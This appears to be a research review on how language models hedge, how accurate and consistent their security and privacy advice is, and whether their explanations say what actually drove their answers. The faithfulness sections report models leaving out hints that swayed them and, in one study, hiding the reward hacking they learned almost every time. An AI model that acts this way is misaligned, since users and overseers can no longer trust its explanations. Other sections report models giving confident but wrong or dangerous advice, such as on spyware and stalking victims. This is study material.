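Rewriting edits the original model's replies without changing the model. Readers interpret the same hedge differently, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence a reply conveys as a range of values, with an average $\mu$ and a measure of how closely readers agree. The starting estimate can come from the wording, from token probabilities or from agreement between repeated answers.

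The next step corrects the average with a formula whose two settings, $w$ and $b$, the researchers fit on graded answers:

$$\mu' = \sigma\left(w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the fit gave $w = 0.5$ and $b = -0.7$, for example, a reply that sounded 90% sure would get a target confidence of about 60%. The system then searches a list for hedges that convey roughly that confidence, and a language model rewrites the reply using them. "The padlock means the shop is genuine" might become "The padlock may mean that the shop is genuine".

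Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models and three sets of questions. It improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used for fitting, and it improved what they call faithfulness by up to 66%. Typical gains were smaller. By faithfulness they mean how little a reader would have to revise an impression of the reply's confidence after learning whether it was right. This differs from faithful calibration as Liu and colleagues measure it. Language models, not people, supplied the confidence values for the list of hedges, so real readers may understand the rewritten replies differently.

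Rewriting need not reduce coverage, because every question still gets an answer. It requires an extra model call, though, and the editing model could change a claim while changing its tone. The correction also can't distinguish two replies that start with the same confidence estimate. If that estimate is based on agreement between answers, bad advice that the model repeats every time gets the same target confidence as equally consistent good advice. The system would then either leave the bad advice sounding certain or hedge the good advice too.

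## How good security answers are, and whether they show doubt

Most of the experiments on hedging and calibration used trivia, exam questions or mathematics problems. Other researchers have graded tens of thousands of security answers, but they mainly measured whether the advice was good and whether a model repeated it. They paid much less attention to whether a user could tell good answers from bad ones.

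### Early tests of everyday advice

*Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (Chen, Arunasalam and Celik, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT and Google's Bard would correct common misconceptions, such as the belief that websites using HTTPS are trustworthy. The models rejected the misconceptions about 70% of the time, according to a summary in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The test used a fixed list of known misconceptions and yes-or-no answers, so it couldn't show how models handle ordinary questions or whether they sound unsure when they are wrong.

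Prakash and colleagues collected 858 open-ended questions, mostly from the help pages of government agencies, banks, security companies and other organisations, and added 42 rewordings. Five security researchers spent six months grading GPT-4's 900 answers against official sources. They counted an answer as accurate if everything in it was correct, and as thorough if it covered everything in the sources.

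| Kind of question | Answers | Fully accurate | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual ("What is malware?") | 437 | 76% | 72% |
| Conceptual | 164 | 72% | 77% |
| Procedural ("How do I…?") | 299 | 69% | 57% |
| All | 900 | 73% | 68% |

Of the 900 answers, 98% were relevant and 83% were direct, meaning that they began by answering the question. Only 415 (46%) met all four standards. Procedural answers were the weakest, with errors in 31% and important omissions in 43%. Answers to questions about particular products, platforms or companies were also weaker. GPT-4's answers to these questions were accurate, thorough and relevant 44% of the time, compared with 60% for other questions.

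The graders rated 26% of the answers as partly correct and only 1% as incorrect. Users therefore need to know which sentences to doubt, and a confidence rating for the whole answer would not tell them. Only 47 of the 900 answers, about 5%, contained a web address, so users usually had no source to check an answer against. Six answers gave email addresses, none of which worked.

### Old rules, padlocks and missing menus

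The researchers sorted the errors in GPT-4's answers into patterns, then found the same patterns in answers from Llama 3 and Gemini. Outdated password advice appeared in 65 answers. GPT-4, for example, recommended mixing upper- and lower-case letters, numbers and symbols, and changing passwords regularly. Research has found that complexity rules make passwords harder to use without making them much more secure, and that regular changes help little unless someone has stolen the password. NIST, the US standards agency, had dropped both recommendations by 2017, but old advice can stay common in training data long after experts abandon it.

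Fifteen answers wrongly treated the browser padlock as a sign that a site is legitimate. For example, when the researchers asked how to avoid phishing, Llama 3's answer recommended checking for HTTPS and a lock icon, and included the sentence "This indicates that the site is secure and legitimate."

Wrong or incomplete menu instructions were the most common problem with the content, at 169 cases. When asked how to configure Safari's security features, Gemini directed the user to a "Preferences" item that is no longer in Safari's menu. Prakash and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because companies change their menus often and because models may mix up the steps for similar products.

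A user can detect the Safari mistake herself, because the menu item isn't there. She can also see the problem with GPT-4's advice to disconnect an infected computer from the internet and then download antivirus software. But nothing she sees on her screen will show her that the password advice or the claim about the lock icon is wrong. All three models recommended making a backup before removing malware, but the backup may include infected files. The user would probably think she had been careful, and might discover the problem only when she restored the backup. Expressing doubt would help most with mistakes like these last three, which are hard for the user to notice.

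The study did not score doubt, and its examples show that counting cautious words would not be enough to measure it. GPT-4 wrote that regular password updates "can help reduce the risk" of unauthorised access, which sounds moderate but doesn't suggest that the advice might be out of date. Refusals were no more informative. Gemini declined, on safety grounds, to list the five most common passwords, so we can't tell whether its list would have been right.

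Prakash and colleagues recommended that developers tell users when a model cannot give a high-confidence answer. They compared this to existing warnings about the date range of a model's training data. But users can't tell from the date the training data ends that password advice changed before then.

### What an average of 82% means

By 2026, the tests were larger and the models were better. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) turned 450 real requests for help on Reddit into questions on nine topics, including scams, hacked accounts, harassment and lost access. The team put each question to 18 models five times, producing 40,500 answers. Most of the team work at Google.

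Experts wrote a separate list of criteria for every question. Some criteria award points for useful facts, and others for avoiding mistakes. The researchers also added standard criteria on delivery, such as putting the most important information first and not overwhelming the user. An answer's score is the share of the available points it earns. The model Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' scores.

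The average score was 82%, and the best model, GPT 5.0, scored 87%. Scores averaged highest on questions about scams (88%) and lowest on questions about blocking, reporting and removing content (77%). Newer versions were not reliably better. Most changes between versions of similar size ranged from a 3-point loss to a 2-point gain, although Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 16 points higher than Qwen 3.

In the paper's detailed results, 14% of answers (about one in seven) scored below 65%, though its summary gives the figure as one in ten. The share ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 (156 of 2,250 answers) to 36% for Qwen 3 (800 of 2,250).

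One of the published examples shows how the scoring works. To destroy sensitive files, a user moves them into an encrypted folder called a vault, locks the vault, deletes its password and shreds the vault with special software. He is fairly sure this works and asks whether he needs all the steps. But moving a file into the vault leaves behind a deleted original, which recovery software may be able to restore. The sample answer missed this and began by calling the method thorough.

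The sample answer scored $24/43 = 55.8\%$, earning 11 of the 25 points for including useful information and 13 of the 18 for avoiding mistakes. It lost 5 points for implying that the method was secure, but because it did so in the opening paragraph, it also gained 3 points for putting the most important information first. Under the grading rules, a serious mistake in the opening paragraph counts as important information.

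An answer of "I don't know" would have made none of the listed mistakes and earned all 18 points for avoiding them, or 42% of the total. This scoring is fairer to abstention than the right-or-wrong tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised, but it also means that scores don't start from zero. An answer that avoided every listed mistake could reach 65% with only 10 of the 25 points for useful information. The 18 models averaged 53% on the vault problem, not far above what they would have earned by abstaining.

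Hedging earns no points in this scoring system and may lose some. An answer gets 5 points if it "states that this approach is not completely effective", and the instructions require this to be fairly explicit. "I'm not sure this method is completely effective" might not qualify, though it would help the user much more than the sample answer did. The closest thing to a criterion on confidence deducts 2 points from answers that overstate how well something works, but the grader may apply it only to explicit and precise claims, such as a stated success rate.

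Meiklejohn and colleagues also left out some of the questions for which doubt matters most. They sensibly excluded questions whose answers depended on a particular version of an app or operating system, because their criteria would soon have been out of date. As a result, the 82% doesn't show whether models have stopped inventing menu steps. They also kept only questions with enough context to answer in a single reply, so the test gives little evidence of whether models ask for missing information.

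### Advice that could hurt someone

The worst answers in HelpBench concerned people at risk from someone they know. When a user asked about removing spyware, most models gave technical instructions without mentioning that an abusive partner might notice the removal and become violent. Another answer suggested that someone hiding from an abuser visit a shop in disguise, and claimed that "abusers rarely go to stores midday". The answer expressed no doubt about this claim, although the word "rarely" makes it sound careful.

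Other answers played down a danger or exaggerated it. Some models treated possible location tracking by a stalker as mere intimidation. One advised a user who suspected malware to get rid of the device, and another called an unfamiliar login "incredibly alarming" without considering that a family member might share the account. Such strong language can make a user think there is more evidence of a threat than there is.

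The researchers selected these examples from the low-scoring answers, so they don't show how often such advice occurs. But the examples illustrate why the average can be misleading. An answer about choosing a password manager that scores 65% might just be incomplete, while an answer about spyware with the same score could put someone in danger.

Asking a second model would not always help. On 7% of the questions, about 31 of the 450, each of the 18 models averaged less than 65%. If they all left out the same warning, as most did in the spyware case, comparing their answers would not reveal the omission.

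### The same question ten times

*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of answers as well as their quality. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, searched a public collection of real conversations with chatbots and found 14,727 messages about security and privacy. They selected 270 that asked for advice or information and sent each one ten times to each of five models. The three commercial models could reason and search the web, as they do by default.

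Two models drafted a checklist for each question, and two researchers revised it. Three models then scored every answer from 1 to 10. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave their own answers the highest scores, so the researchers averaged the three models' scores. They treated an average of at least 7 over the ten answers as good enough.

| Model | Mean score | Questions with good-enough answers | Questions with consistent answers |
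|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

The 98% and the 73% accuracy from 2024 are based on different standards, so the gap doesn't mean that security advice has improved. Prakash and colleagues counted an answer as accurate only if it contained no errors, while a score of 7 here means "good but improvable". The checklists also cover ethics, so part of the score reflects refusals rather than correct facts. For example, the checklist for a question about hiding a small computer from a police search required the model to refuse.

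To measure consistency, the researchers took the sentences that the graders had quoted as evidence and used another program to test whether the quotes from each pair of answers implied one another. They called the answers to a question consistent if the average result was above 0.5. Llama 4 was the most consistent model, with consistent answers to 263 questions, only one more than GPT 5.5.

Llama 4's answers had by far the lowest quality. They fell short of the good-enough mark on about 143 of the 270 questions, but were inconsistent on only 7. Even if all 7 were among the weak ones, Llama 4 gave consistent answers that were not good enough on at least 136 questions, half the total. A user who checked for bad advice by repeating each question and looking for inconsistent answers would have been warned about at most 5% of the questions with weak answers.

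Some of Llama 4's errors were plain factual mistakes. It wrote that Google Workspace can automatically delete inactive users' accounts, which Google's guide contradicts. It also interpreted "dox", which means to publish someone's private information, as the antibiotic doxycycline.

The better models made subtler errors. When a user asked whether a site was safe because it used HTTPS, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in one answer that HTTPS guarantees that the connection is encrypted and that the site has a valid certificate for its domain. In another, it stated that HTTPS means only that the connection is encrypted. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10.

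The first answer is more accurate, since the certificate does show that its holder controls the domain. But the contradiction matters less than it might seem, because both answers told the user that HTTPS doesn't make a site safe and warned that most phishing sites use it. That advice is clearly better than Llama 3's about the lock icon. According to the paper's appendix, its examples come from outside the formal evaluation, so this pair can't show how common such contradictions are. Still, the two answers disagree about exactly what HTTPS guarantees, and each uses the word "only" and doesn't hedge on the disputed point.

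The difference between a second pair of answers could matter more in practice. Both of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers about recommended file permissions on Linux gave the same default settings, but only one added stricter settings for private data. The defaults let other accounts on the same computer read the files. A reader of the shorter answer would have had no reason to suspect anything was missing.

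Prakash and colleagues had checked repeated answers too, but with only seven questions. They rated the answers as mostly similar in 20 of 21 sets and decided to collect one answer per question for the main study. The larger test also found that answers were usually consistent. Neither study measured whether models hedged more on the questions where their answers varied, which would have directly tested faithful calibration.

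### Gaps that repetition can't find

Chai, Sun and Staddon (2026), in *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge*, tried to find mistakes that a model repeats every time by adding official information to the question. An official definition should change few of a model's answers if its knowledge of the subject is already good, so many changed answers may indicate a gap.

They tested this with complaints that people had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US government agency. Five models answered yes or no to whether each complaint described a particular problem. For one set of 1,357 complaints, the problem was impostor scams, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts. For another set of 981, it was identity theft. The models judged every complaint without a definition of the problem and again with definitions from five government bodies and AARP,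 a non-profit organisation for older people.

The researchers measured how much the answers changed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of complaints on which two sets of answers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a model labels 20 of 100 complaints as scams when given no definition and 20 when given one, and 16 complaints are in both groups. The two sets of answers agree on those 16 and on 76 others, so $p_o$ is 0.92. Chance would give $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$, so kappa is $(0.92 - 0.68)/0.32 = 0.75$. A model passed only if kappa was at least 0.85 for every definition, so this one would fail even though its answers to 92% of the complaints didn't change.

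GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the test on impostor scams, while GPT 5.2, GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed. The researchers then compared the answers with their own labels. Without a definition, the two models that passed were right about 80% of the time when they labelled a complaint as an impostor scam, compared with 52% to 71% for the others. The test therefore identified the weaker models on impostor scams without needing labels.

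All five models did poorly at recognising identity theft. GPT 5.5 found 86% of the real cases, but it was right about only half of the complaints it labelled as identity theft. Those figures imply that it also mislabelled about two thirds of the other complaints. Its F1 score, which combines the first two rates, was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for a program that answered "yes" every time.

GPT 5.5's results were nearly the same when the researchers repeated the test without a definition. It also gave similar answers with six of the eight identity theft definitions, but failed because of the other two. A model can therefore give similar answers across repeated runs and most official definitions and still be wrong about half the cases it flags.

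Whether the models lacked knowledge is less clear. The researchers followed a legal definition and distinguished identity theft from other fraud, such as charges to a card the victim already had. Not all the official definitions made that distinction, and four of them lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 72% to about 52%. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions were less clear than those for impostor scams, so some of the failure may come from an unclear question. In that case, the model needs to be given the definition to use.

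A yes-or-no format hides that difference. If someone writes that a stranger has used her bank card, a model could say this is fraud but might not count as identity theft unless the thief also opened an account in her name. The test made the models answer in one word, so it measured how easily their answers changed, which is related to internal confidence, but gave them no chance to express doubt.

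### Reading threat reports

Professionals use models for narrower tasks, and software often processes the results before anyone reads them. Security analysts study threat reports to learn who is behind an attack, how the attackers got in and which software flaws they used. Public catalogues list each known flaw under a CVE number, so an error in one digit can lead a company to fix the wrong flaw.

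Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 reports of attacks by advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that target particular organisations. In one task, a model read a report and extracted the group's name, the start date of its campaign, the CVE numbers and the method of attack. In the other, the model received only a group's name and had to supply facts such as its country and goals from memory.

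The reports averaged 3,009 words, and 76% of the items models extracted from them were correct. Earlier studies had reported 83% to 89%, but with inputs of about 18 to 106 words. The studies differ in more than length, but a whole report would probably be harder because it may mention other groups that used the same method, or earlier attacks by the same group, which the model has to leave out. One report about a group called APT37 described an attack through links in deceptive emails but also contained a passage saying that the method was unknown.

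The researchers measured consistency by giving models the same prompts several times and calculating how much their performance varied. They also measured calibration, using expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score to compare the models' token probabilities with the correct answers. They concluded that the models were inconsistent when they supplied facts from memory, and poorly calibrated and overconfident in both tasks. Adding examples to the prompt or training the models further only partly solved these problems.

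Overconfidence is especially dangerous when software accepts or rejects items automatically. Suppose a company's software accepts every item with a confidence of at least 90%. If the model is calibrated, no more than about 10 of every 100 accepted items should be wrong. If only 76 are right, the other 24 may lead the company to blame the wrong group or fix the wrong flaw. If the model is underconfident, the software could discard a correctly extracted CVE number, and the company would leave that flaw open.

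The study measured a form of confidence that an analyst reading a model's summary would not see. It didn't test whether the model wrote "possibly APT37" when its probabilities were low. The models are also old, and newer ones may well extract more from a long report. But the reports covered groups known by 2020, so the models had probably seen much of the information in training, an advantage they would not have with a report on a new attack.

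### Confidence about software flaws

Calibration had received little attention in this field. Mezzi and colleagues knew of only one earlier article on it in related work, and that article was about generating code. Looking for flaws in existing code adds another difficulty, because most code that a company checks will not contain the flaw in question.

Suppose a model examines a test set of 1,000 pieces of code, half of them flawed. It detects 90% of the flawed pieces and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. That makes 450 correct warnings and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its warnings are right. If the model states 95% confidence in each warning, it is well calibrated on this test.

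The company then runs the same model on 1,000 pieces of its own code, of which only 10 are flawed. The model finds 9 of them and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990. Only 15% of its warnings are right, although it detects flaws just as well as before and is still correct about 95% of the code overall. If it still states 95% confidence in its warnings, it is overconfident by 80 percentage points.

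A calibration figure for flaw detection is hard to interpret without knowing how common flaws were in the test. The company could correct the model's stated confidence by having experts check a sample of the model's warnings about the company's own code.

Chai and colleagues drew their complaints from categories chosen because impostor scams were more common in them, and 13.8% of the final set were impostor scams. Among ordinary messages with fewer scams, a larger share of the models' scam warnings would be false.

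### Whether anyone scored the doubt

| Study | What it measured | Did it score signs of doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Accuracy, thoroughness, relevance, directness | No |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | Facts and delivery, averaged over five answers | No, apart from a small penalty for overstated effectiveness |
| Kim and colleagues | Quality and agreement over ten answers | No separate score |
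| Chai and colleagues | Changes in yes-or-no answers | No, the format ruled it out |
| Mezzi and colleagues | Correct items, consistency, calibration | Token probabilities only, not wording |

An assistant's accuracy and consistency don't show whether it warns users about its bad answers. Two assistants could give the same 450 answers, 45 of them bad, and repeat them exactly each time. They would be equally accurate and consistent, but if one added a specific warning to each bad answer and the other never did, only the first one's users would know where to be careful. Sadi and colleagues found that about three quarters of wrong answers to trivia questions had no hedge, but we don't know the figure for security advice.

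Kim and colleagues already have ten answers to every question, with quotes that show where each answer addresses an item on the checklist. Researchers could score each quote's faithful calibration by comparing it with the other nine answers, as Liu and colleagues did for general knowledge. They would also need experts to grade each claim to find out whether the hedged claims were the incorrect ones.

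A test of this kind would have to distinguish safety warnings from hedges. The spyware answers needed a warning of danger, while the answer about the encrypted vault needed to express doubt about its claim that the method was thorough.

### What a useful hedge would mark

The errors in these studies suggest that security answers could usefully show doubt about a product's version, the date of some guidance, or a fact the user hasn't given.

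| Source of doubt | A useful hedge | How the user can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | "Older versions of Safari have this under Preferences. If you don't see that, look for Settings." | Check the menu |
| Date of guidance | "Official advice on changing passwords regularly has changed, so this rule may be out of date." | Look up the current guidance |
| Missing fact | "This may be card fraud rather than identity theft. Has anyone opened a new account in your name?" | Answer the question |

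A fact the user hasn't mentioned can matter more than anything else in the answer. Before explaining how to remove spyware, a model should ask whether the person who installed it might notice the removal and react violently. If the user says yes, the right advice may be to contact a domestic violence service from a different device before touching the phone. A general hedge such as "Spyware removal may not always be effective" would not address this danger.

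Professional answers can mark the same three things. A reply about a software flaw might read: "According to the manufacturer's bulletin of 3 March, the flaw affects version 4.2 and earlier. I don't know which version you have installed." An analyst can check the bulletin and the version. When summarizing a threat report, the model could mark an attack method as uncertain because two passages disagree, as they did in the report on APT37.

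A model may not recognise that its information is old, so developers might want an outside cue for when to add a hedge. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the name of a company, product or platform in a question could prompt a model to rely more on official sources. The same cue could trigger a warning, but it would be imprecise. Of their 900 questions, 398 named a product, platform or company. Warnings on all 398 answers would have covered about 223 that were inaccurate, incomplete or irrelevant and 175 that were fine, and would have missed about 201 other flawed answers.

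Those numbers give an AUROC of about 0.58, hardly better than the hedges that models add unprompted on trivia questions. A product name is more useful for showing users what to check than for predicting whether the answer is wrong. In the Safari case, the answer needed only a note beside the word "Preferences".

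## Whether a model's explanation says how it reached the answer

A user who doubts a model's security answer can ask why it gave that answer. The reply will nearly always sound sensible, but how useful it is depends on what the user wanted to know.

### What a user may want from "why?"

Suppose an office worker receives an email with an invoice attached. She gives the email to a language model and writes, "My colleague has already approved this. Is it safe to open?" The model answers that it is. When she asks why, it replies that the sender's address uses the supplier's real domain.

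She may want reasons that support the claim, so that she can judge it herself. The sender's address is one such reason. It is weak evidence, because criminals can forge an address or write from an account they have broken into. But she can check it, and it supports the claim equally well whether or not the model relied on it.

She may also want to know what produced the answer. Suppose the model would have called the email suspicious if she had left out the remark about her colleague. Then the remark made the difference, and an explanation that cites only the address is plausible but not faithful. This matters because she wanted a second opinion and got largely her colleague's, with a reason attached that he may never have considered. If he only glanced at the email, nobody has checked it carefully.

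Or she may have more emails to check and want to predict how the model will judge them. The explanation suggests that the model will approve other messages from this address and reject messages from a lookalike. If the verdict depended on her remark instead, both predictions could be wrong.

### Testing an explanation with an added cue

Without looking inside the network, researchers can still learn what influenced an answer by changing the question. The standard test adds a cue that shouldn't decide the answer:

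1. Ask the question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Ask again with the cue added and everything else the same.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue suggests.
4. Check whether the explanation in those cases acknowledges the cue.

Suppose a model calls 100 emails suspicious. When the researchers add "My colleague has already approved this", it calls 30 of them safe. In 12 of those 30 cases the explanation mentions the colleague, and in the other 18 it cites only things like the sender's address. The acknowledgement rate is

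$$\frac{\text{changed answers whose explanation acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all changed answers}} = \frac{12}{30} = 40\%$$

The rate excludes the 70 emails whose verdict stayed the same, because the cue had no visible effect to acknowledge. It therefore doesn't show how easily a model is swayed. A model that changed only two verdicts and didn't mention the colleague either time would score 0%, although it would be the safer one for screening emails.

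A single changed answer could also be chance. Repeating each version helps, and so does varying the factor that the explanation cites. For one of the 18 emails, the results might look like this:

| Sender's address | "Safe" without the remark | "Safe" with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's real domain | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Lookalike domain | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The remark adds 15 or 16 "safe" verdicts and the real domain only one or two, so the explanation cites a factor that hardly mattered. If the bottom right figure were 1 of 20 instead, the model would have needed both the remark and the real domain to answer "safe", and the explanation would be true but incomplete.

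The office worker can run a short version herself by pasting the email into a new conversation without mentioning her colleague.

### What the cue tests found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models difficult reasoning tasks and added misleading features to the prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

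Newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, still often fail to mention what changed their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length does not indicate completeness. Rewarding the models for correct outcomes during training raised these rates modestly, then the gains levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

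Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions from the same two sets. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, chosen at random. Depending on the model, 20% to 45% of answers changed to the hinted option. Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. By that standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 changed answers, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates were only weakly related to model size.

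A second method gave 82.6% on the same answers. It first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods differ most on hints that apply social pressure:

| Hint pointing to the wrong option | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
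| "You" chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Question data lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The office worker's remark about her colleague is most like the professor's opinion, the case where the estimates differ most. Reasoning such as "The professor favours C. Let me check. Yes, C fits" contains a phrase the search looks for, so the search counts it as an acknowledgement. A judge who asks whether the conclusion depends on the professor may well say no. If the model told the office worker, "Your colleague approved it, and the address looks right too", she would at least know that her remark had played some part, even though the strict standard would not count the reply as an acknowledgement.

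The lowest figure in the table, 35.5%, may also be partly an effect of chance. Young tested another hint that only reordered the options to put the wrong one first. It changed 186 of 5,976 answers, about 3%, which gives a rough idea of how often an answer moves to a particular wrong option by chance. The 35.5% is for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed only 650 answers. If 186 of those changed by chance, their explanations had no influence from the hint to acknowledge, and the rate among the rest would be about 50%.

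DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% from 2025. The increase isn't evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledgement was broader, and the company running the model may have updated it. Comparisons between models aren't much more reliable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by Claude's judgement and first by the other method, although Young describes the ranking as stable under both. The best-supported result is that every model sometimes left out a hint that had apparently changed its answer.

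### When leaving something out is not unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that the cue test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network's computation has so many interacting parts that any short text about it has to leave most of them out. Much of the reasoning that the cue test had rejected was faithful by other measures, including more than half of it for some models. Models also mentioned the hint much more often with a larger budget for generating text, in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

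They also found that a hint can change the answer by influencing the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. In the email case, the remark about the colleague might make the model more likely to bring up reassuring details in its chain of thought. The model would then write about the genuine address and conclude from that that the email is safe. The address would be part of how the model reached the verdict, but without the remark, the model might have written about the unusual payment request instead.

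This is a good objection to treating every omission as a false account, but it applies less to the office worker, because the explanation left out the part she needed. It could omit thousands of details about the network without misleading her, but omitting that her own remark changed the verdict does mislead her. Whether an explanation is complete enough depends on what the user would do differently if she knew the rest, and here she would ask her colleague what he had checked.

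The objection also shows why one kind of test isn't enough. Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose work Young also describes, cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed. Answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. A test like this can show that the text about the address contributed to the verdict, but not why the model wrote about the address.

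### Explanations as predictors

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that if an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

In one task, a model reads a short profile of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its verdict. A second model, the predictor, then reads the profile of another real patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. It predicts the first model's verdict on the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation emphasised age, the predictor should predict a different verdict for a much younger patient.

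The measure is the share of the predictor's possible improvement that the explanation delivers. With $A_0$ for the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ for its accuracy with it,

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results of five predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy overall, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, a normalised gain of $0.0955/0.275 \approx 35\%$, which means they removed about a third of the predictors' errors.

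However, an unfaithful explanation could still help the predictor by giving a sensible account of the case. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

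That is the most interesting result in the paper, but it also shows that this advantage is small. A model that had seen only the question and the answer could provide most of the predictive benefit. Some of the benefit came from correcting a common error, in which the predictors forecast a new verdict but the model repeated its old one. For one predictor, explanations cut such errors from 35% to 18%.

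Averages also hide some bad cases. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the predictors may already have been wrong beforehand. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. Like the sender's address, the principle was reasonable to cite, but it evidently didn't determine the choice.

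People may benefit less from explanations than the predictor models did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped most when they contained a rule that also covered the new question. Persuasive but irrelevant explanations could mislead participants. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The study was small, and GPT-4 is an old model.

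### Stated confidence and explanations

Mayne and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence as high, medium or low. The results are exploratory, but they connect explanations with calibration in an unexpected way:

| Stated confidence | Predictor's gain from the explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57.3% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58.1% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 67.8% |

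Higher confidence went with more useful explanations, but not with more correct answers. The models chose "low" in only about 2% of cases, so the surprisingly high accuracy of those answers deserves little weight. The difference between high and medium was consistent in the commercial models and mixed in the smaller open-weight ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. The tasks matter too, because a short profile often isn't enough to tell whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will resign. Confidence might match correctness better on questions with clearer answers.

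Perhaps a model states high confidence when it applies a clear rule, even if the rule is bad. This would fit the finding by Yax and colleagues that models' predictions of their own accuracy followed consistency on unfamiliar subjects.

Some models gave different answers when asked the same question again. Mayne and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful explanation would mention this inconsistency, but they never saw one that did.

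### Why both sets of results can hold

Suppose a model screens 100 emails. In 90 cases the verdict depends on the address and the links, and the explanation mentions them. In the other 10, the remark about a colleague decides the verdict, but the explanation still cites the address. A cue test that covers only those 10 would correctly show an acknowledgement rate of zero, and a prediction test that varies the addresses and links would correctly show that the explanations are very useful.

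The two kinds of test also vary different things. Mayne and colleagues changed features that the question presents as relevant, such as a patient's age, which a model will naturally discuss when it explains its verdict. The cue tests add something a good answer would not rely on. People seldom give such reasons in written explanations, so a model trained on human text may rarely give them either. A prediction test could detect the problem in the email case only if it included emails with and without the remark.

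Mayne and colleagues argue that cue tests are becoming less useful as better models stop following the cues. If a cue changed only three answers in a thousand, the acknowledgement rate would be based on three explanations. They quote the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, where Anthropic admits that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. Young's hints still changed at least a fifth of answers, but those tests used open-weight models, so the argument may hold for the strongest commercial ones.

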